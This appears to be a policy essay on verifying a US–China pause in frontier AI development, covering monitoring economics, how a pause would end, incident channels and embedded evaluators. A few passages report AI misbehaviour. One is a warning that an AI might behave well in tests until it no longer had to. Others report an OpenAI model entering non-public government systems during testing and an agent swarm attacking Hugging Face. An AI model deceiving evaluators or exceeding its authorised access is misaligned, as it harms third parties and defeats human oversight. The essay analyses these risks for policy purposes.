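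Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating within this window. Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret programme, and *w* the response window in months. The chance of exposing a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 units to each country, a successful breakout is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. If monitoring exposes the cheat in time, the other country restarts its programme and both end up in the race. Cheating does not pay when

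3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

which works out as

m ≥ 0.383/w

This is the lower bound on monitoring, and it rises as the window shrinks.

Each of the two countries gains 1.5 units by cooperating instead of racing, but monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. They will refuse the agreement if that loss exceeds the gain, so the upper bound on *m* is 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed to deter | Most the countries will pay for |
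|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.056 |

The two bounds meet in month 18.9, when the window is about 6.9 months. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but doing so would cost them more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause, by which time a country that cheated could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree.

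These dates are illustrative. Gan did not estimate the payoffs or the cost of monitoring from evidence, and he took the follower's lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Small changes in the assumptions can change the dates a lot. The last date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9 if there is a two-month delay in responding to a violation, or if compute doubles every three months. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and does not depend on learning from it, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost.

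The model also leaves out the harm from exposing secrets, because it counts only the resources that countries spend on monitoring. Including that harm could prevent an agreement. The example assumes a cost of 27 per unit of monitoring, and an agreement cannot start if that cost rises above 47. Governments would therefore not agree even at the beginning if they valued the secrets they would lose at about three-quarters of what they spent on monitoring, and the loss grew in proportion to the monitoring. Inspection could also speed up the follower's learning. In a simpler version of Gan's formula, with constant research speeds, doubling the rate at which the follower learns from the leader cuts its catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.

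Another weakness is that Gan's lower bound is only enough to deter cheating. As with nuclear disarmament, reassuring a government takes much more than deterring its rival. At the start of the pause, the bound requires just a 32 per cent chance of exposing a cheat in time, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that wanted to limit that risk to 10 per cent would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what the countries in the example will pay for.

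The threat to restart also has to be believable. When Gan replaces his original payoffs with the AI Futures Project's estimates of danger, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than race, so the follower has no reason to fear exposure. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research make a race less dangerous, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Fred Iklé raised the problem of how to respond to cheating in 1961, but it takes an unusual form here because the response may be as dangerous as the cheating.

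If compute grows during a halt, the response window shrinks, and monitoring has to improve to provide the same protection. Gan's model supports this general point better than it supports any particular date. The example also shows why a small amount of hidden compute matters. The follower's own research is only as productive as it would be with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute, but the follower catches a halted leader within a year because it starts close behind and learns from the leader.

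Governments could avoid much of this problem by stopping the growth of compute, because the window in Gan's model would then not shrink. But Plan A relies on AI to make economies grow very quickly during the slowdown, so it would let compute keep growing under a cap. Kokotajlo proposes instead that if the deal breaks down, countries destroy the data centres built after it was made, which would return them roughly to where they started. A country that had just broken the agreement would probably have little reason to destroy its own data centres, though. Plan A's chips would eventually have security features that let either government halt their work at any time, which could help enforce Kokotajlo's proposal. These features would also let each government shut down much of the other's economy, perhaps because of a false alarm, and they would not affect hidden chips that lacked them.

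A less drastic solution is to make the agreement more valuable. Gan finds that if both countries also commit to equal, verified amounts of safety research, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. A safer pause is worth more to the countries, so they have less reason to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. But cooperation still ends well short of the five-year pause in Plan A.

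### How a halt would end

Anthropic demands that a pause specify the conditions for lifting it. Inspectors would then have to verify that it was safe to resume, as well as that everyone had stopped.

Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when to end an AI agreement. Finke looked at nuclear, naval, biological and environmental agreements and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. They mainly set rules for countries that want to leave early. He compares the options for an AI agreement by how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much freedom they leave to governments, and whether they have worked before.

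A fixed end date is easy to verify, but reaching it doesn't show that the danger has fallen. Developers who expected the halt to lapse could spend it preparing to race as soon as it ended. In Gan's model, though, a fixed date has an advantage, because near the end a party that cheats no longer has time to catch up before everyone restarts. The parties could instead ask a council of experts whether the danger had fallen, as Scher and colleagues suggest when they refer to a scientific consensus on methods for controlling superintelligence. The council's judgment would track the danger better, but governments might not accept it, and companies with a lot of money at stake would try to influence it.

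The evidence may be unreliable. Kokotajlo warns that a capable AI system with dangerous goals might recognise its situation and behave well until it no longer had to, so passing a test would not show that it was safe. Under Plan A, the pause could therefore continue indefinitely if researchers had not solved this problem. That would be cautious, but it would remove the fixed end date and leave more time for the response window to shrink.

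Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new international organisation works out the conditions for safe development. Any country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest large data centre took about that long to build, and he wants members to have time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips. MIRI's draft sets a 12-month notice period, which would give the remaining members more protection, but a government that fears being trapped may refuse to join.

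Finke's plan postpones the hardest question, and that may be the only way to get an agreement. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly left the terms of disarmament to later negotiations. But Finke's plan at least sets a date on which the parties must decide, and its restrictions bind both leading countries until then.

### Limits on a halt, and reasons not to want one

Hidden compute limits how strict a halt can be but does not block every halt. Inspectors could probably enforce a ban on training runs that need hundreds of thousands of chips, but not a ban on all runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Better algorithms limit how long a halt based on compute can last. Governments could extend it by restricting research, but that would require far more intrusive checks.

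The fear of exposing secrets comes closest to blocking any halt. Two governments that expect each other to exploit every inspection may find no level of access that both can accept, even for a short agreement. But an agreement to switch off large clusters would expose less than one with detailed rules on research, so secrecy is a stronger objection to complicated agreements than to simple ones. The shortage of time mostly limits how long a halt can last. It could also prevent a halt from starting if the rivals are nearly equal, monitoring is expensive or neither side can respond quickly.

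Much of the remaining opposition concerns political will. Choussat and Khoja think political will is the only thing missing. That claim is too strong, given how much their inspectors would see. Kokotajlo's team considers verification feasible but gives Plan A or something like it only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Daley points out that a country that expects its lead to bring a lasting advantage has little reason to accept even a system of mutual warning.

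Chinese observers also have reasons to question American motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before it raised the idea of a pause. A halt would preserve the lead of the companies already ahead, much as the Baruch Plan would have preserved the American lead in atomic weapons until the plan's final stage. Inspectors could confirm that both countries had stopped, but that would not persuade the country that was behind to accept staying behind.

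## Which partial AI agreements could come first?

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents, and to keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of these promises slows AI development or includes a way to check compliance. The proposed next steps are progressively more demanding.

| Step | What the parties promise | What outsiders could check | What it could make possible |
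|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | To discuss risks and testing | Whether officials meet | Shared definitions |
| Incident channel | To report serious AI incidents | Little, unless a hidden incident comes out | An agreed list of incidents |
| Notice of training runs | To declare large runs in advance | Roughly, the site and its power use | A baseline for limits |
| Embedded evaluators | To let outsiders work inside AI companies | Company practices, for those with access | Trained inspectors and tested methods |
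| Pacing in democracies | To keep common standards and slow down | Whatever the evaluators can measure | An offer to China |
| US–China limits | To cap the pace or size of development | Chips and declared work, with better tools | A halt, if both want one |

### Talking and warning

In September 2026, American officials led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a dialogue on AI to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Days later in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and set the next exchange for November. The two governments use different names for the talks because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence" and Beijing does not. But China welcomed the talks as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

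Describing the American agenda on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models and to set up a direct line for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the line, what counted as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that China's summary of the plan did not mention testing.

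Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told an American television channel the next day that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump said that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the governments would negotiate them. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control.

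The understanding extends a 2024 agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and it would be very hard to verify. Suppose an AI system recommends a missile strike and an officer has ten seconds to approve it. A foreign satellite would detect the same launch whether the officer considered the recommendation or just pressed the button. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human involvement is enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice.

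Erica Lonergan, a scholar of international security, thinks such promises should be judged as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. In War on the Rocks (2026), she applies this to the dialogue and the incident channel. Both countries want to win the competition over AI, but neither wants to start a war by accident. She says a false, AI-generated intelligence report nearly caused a war between them in the spring of 2026. Being able to explain an event quickly is useful to both, even if they agree on nothing else. She doubts that they would accept limits on AI soon, because cheating would be hard to detect and nobody knows how much military advantage AI will bring.

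Lonergan's main precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation. The hotline eventually led to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987, which also began handling cyber incidents in 2013. In October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn President Putin about interference in the American election.

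So confidence-building measures can grow, but this one took 24 years to produce the centres. Governments can also drop such measures easily. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement. Lonergan acknowledges this, and warns that negotiating these measures can become an end in itself. She also says that once two rivals have agreed on normal behaviour, a departure from it can serve as an early warning.

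The AI channel can't do much until the two governments agree on what to report. During internal training and testing in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an American model entered a Chinese ministry's computers in the same way, officials in Beijing might well take it for an operation by American intelligence. In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that a technical event could be misread as an attack.

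A warning from Washington would help only if Beijing believed it, but a government that had ordered the attack could send the same warning. Including the agents' logs would make the warning more convincing, but would also reveal more about the model. The two governments could start by reviewing some past incidents and deciding which ones they would have wanted to hear about, which would require no inspectors and reveal very little.

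### Declaring large training runs

Governments could also announce some activities in advance, as the United States and Russia still do with missile launches. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would announce every large training run beforehand. Each announcement might give the site, the number of chips and the dates.

Satellites and power data could confirm that the declared site exists and is busy, but not what it is computing or whether its operator failed to declare another run. Until monitors can check the computation itself, such declarations would mostly be a confidence-building measure.

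Negotiators would first have to define a training run, which is becoming harder. Developers begin with pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of general data, and continue with post-training, which teaches it particular skills and behaviour. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic together divide their compute. Pre-training's share was 67 per cent in early 2024 and is projected to fall to 7 per cent in late 2026, while post-training's share is projected to rise from about 5 per cent to 55 per cent. A treaty that covered only pre-training would therefore miss nearly nine-tenths of the compute the two companies are projected to use for training in late 2026.

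Post-training may also be more or less continuous, with no obvious launch date to announce. Declaring each site's total training compute every three months might work better. This would reveal a little less about when the next model was due, though Daley's concern about what an analyst could infer from such figures would remain. It would also give later negotiators a baseline, which SALT never provided for warheads.

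### Observers inside companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. OpenAI promised something similar, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

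On 15 October, Anthropic began giving six people from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, access to company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. Employees may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

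Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. A middle tier of evaluators receives more information than SecureBio and can publish without permission.

OpenAI has also accepted some deadlines by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement among six companies on internal controls and outside audits. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies only "will aim" to have board committees that review compliance meet by that January date. The broadcaster CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these dates. Meeting the deadlines would not fully keep OpenAI's September promise, because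 an auditor who checks a company's controls has a narrower job than an evaluator who works alongside its researchers.

A separate METR project shows how much of the evidence an evaluator sees can be withheld from the public. METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision but accepted that it makes METR's work harder for others to check.

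This is the transparency-security trade-off between a company and its own public. The trade-off would be worse between countries, because Chinese developers are among the competitors who could use the missing evidence. The evidence that might convince an official in Beijing is also the evidence Anthropic has most reason to withhold.

That official would have to believe that METR had seen everything relevant, that it had reported honestly, and that no other American company or agency was running a secret project. Someone who thought each of these was 80 per cent likely, independently of the others, would be only 51 per cent sure of all three. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially, which makes them independent of Anthropic but not of the United States. American officials would presumably have the same objection to a Chinese evaluator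 working inside DeepSeek.

Embedding evaluators in AI companies is still useful preparation for an international agreement. METR's staff can learn which records would expose a broken promise and which ones a company can keep private without weakening the check. If China placed evaluators in its own companies, the two groups could compare methods without sharing their findings. Teams with members from both groups could come later.

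### Slowing down at home and abroad

Embedded evaluators are the first step in Amodei's plan. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors to arrange, so they would need government help. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei does not insist on a strict order, and training would continue throughout.

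Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it to make models safer. Where his essay mentions the aim of "pacing the frontier", it links to a July 2026 letter from AI company employees.

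Pacing in democracies alone might not gain that much time. Qian quotes Amodei's own warning that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. Suppose American developers are *m* months ahead and slow to a fraction *s* of their usual speed, while Chinese developers keep going at full speed. China then catches up after

m / (1 − s) months

An eight-month lead runs out after 16 months if the Americans go at half speed and after 32 months if they go at three-quarters speed. Either way, they end up eight months behind where they would otherwise have been. A gentler slowdown lasts longer, but the total delay can't exceed the original lead.

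If the American lead is less than a year, as talk of China being "months behind" suggests, Amodei would need China's cooperation to gain the year or two he wants. This is probably somewhat pessimistic, because Chinese developers learn from American models and might slow down if American developers did.

Amodei wants to keep the lead as large as possible, which makes that cooperation harder to get. In November he repeated that the United States should maintain its export controls on chips while it seeks coordination with China. China would then have to discuss limits on its AI with a government that was still trying to slow China's AI development.

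His November essay also proposes American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development completely. Speed limits require a way to measure speed. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic but still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain about how to put it together. A law might need a cruder measure that is easier to check, such as the total compute used for training.

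MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would have owners switch off any chips that inspectors could not yet monitor. Amodei would instead let development continue while people work out how to check it.

The order determines who bears the consequences if monitoring tools arrive late. Under MIRI's draft, chip owners lose money, which gives them a strong reason to help build the tools. Under Amodei's plan, development continues without adequate checks. But under MIRI's order, governments would have to make the largest sacrifice at the beginning, when they have the least experience of each other's compliance.

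Governments could soften this by introducing a halt in stages, based on the size of the site. They could start with data centres of 100,000 chips, which are easy to find, then cover those with 10,000, and leave clusters of 1,000 until inspectors could reliably find them. This would stop the largest projects first and give inspectors experience on the easiest cases. But cheats would know which sizes were still exempt, so the stages would have to follow each other fairly quickly.

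### Preparing before there is an agreement

Some work can begin without a treaty. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, has proposed an exchange between experts, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has made recommendations on verification research. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another think tank, suggests that the United States and China start by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. He warns that distrust could hinder even this.

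The scientists who met in Geneva in 1958 set an encouraging precedent for such exchanges, but secrecy later hid the Air Force's mistake about Soviet earthquakes for years. AI experts would do better to work with data that both sides can examine.

The United States and China could start with joint trials of verification equipment, using published models. American engineers could train one on a test cluster while a Chinese team used network taps and power sensors to work out what the chips were doing. The Americans could then try to hide some extra computation, and the teams could swap roles. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The AI trials would show how much hidden computation the equipment misses, without exposing a commercial model or a military data centre.

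Research of this kind has to start early because Harack and colleagues expect the tools to take five years. It would also make political motives easier to judge, because a government that had helped test the equipment could no longer say that nobody knew how to verify an agreement.

### Would these steps lead to limits?

People usually hope that partial agreements will build the tools and working habits a larger one needs. METR's work at Anthropic is already building some of them. The US–China dialogue has done less so far, though it is only a few months old. Officials who can't agree on what counts as an AI incident are unlikely to agree on which experiments to ban, so agreeing on a definition of an incident would be progress.

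But AI may advance faster than negotiations. Amodei measures the danger from a stronger swarm in months, while the hotline took decades to develop into something larger. In Gan's model, monitoring a pause also becomes harder as compute grows. Governments therefore have good reason to pursue several steps at once, such as funding verification research while still arguing about the incident channel. The channel is still worth setting up, because it takes little time and could prevent a crisis that would end the other talks.

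Chinese observers worry more about who benefits. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while the United States keeps its technological advantage, according to the state-run Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent likewise argues that American companies must keep their lead because that lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the military understanding does not affect the competition.

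American policy in the week of the Shenzhen meeting fitted that description. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. This need not harm the incident channel, because neither country loses its place in the race by reporting an accident. It is a bigger problem for an agreement on limits, because China would stay behind if both countries kept the same pace, as such an agreement could allow.

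The American government also opposes slowing down for reasons other than China. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA, although he added that "we have to watch it". Some members of Congress disagree, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative who called that month for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

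Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, doubts that a larger American lead would make Washington more willing to slow down. Several people there told Qian that the United States should first get further ahead, but none could say how far would be enough, and they could always point to another Chinese strength. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian replies that electricity can't make up for China's lack of advanced chips. Chinese-born researchers do not seem to be leaving the United States in large numbers either, since of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

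Qian's evidence about attitudes in Washington is anecdotal, but the administration's tighter chip controls and Trump's remarks are consistent with it. If no lead ever feels large enough, pacing will never begin under a plan that requires a comfortable lead first. American officials could test their own sincerity by naming in advance the lead at which they would start to slow down, such as nine months on an agreed set of benchmarks. Choosing the benchmarks would be difficult, and China might hide its best models to make the gap look larger. Even so, Chinese officials could hold Washington to a stated figure, which would be harder to change than a general wish to be further ahead.
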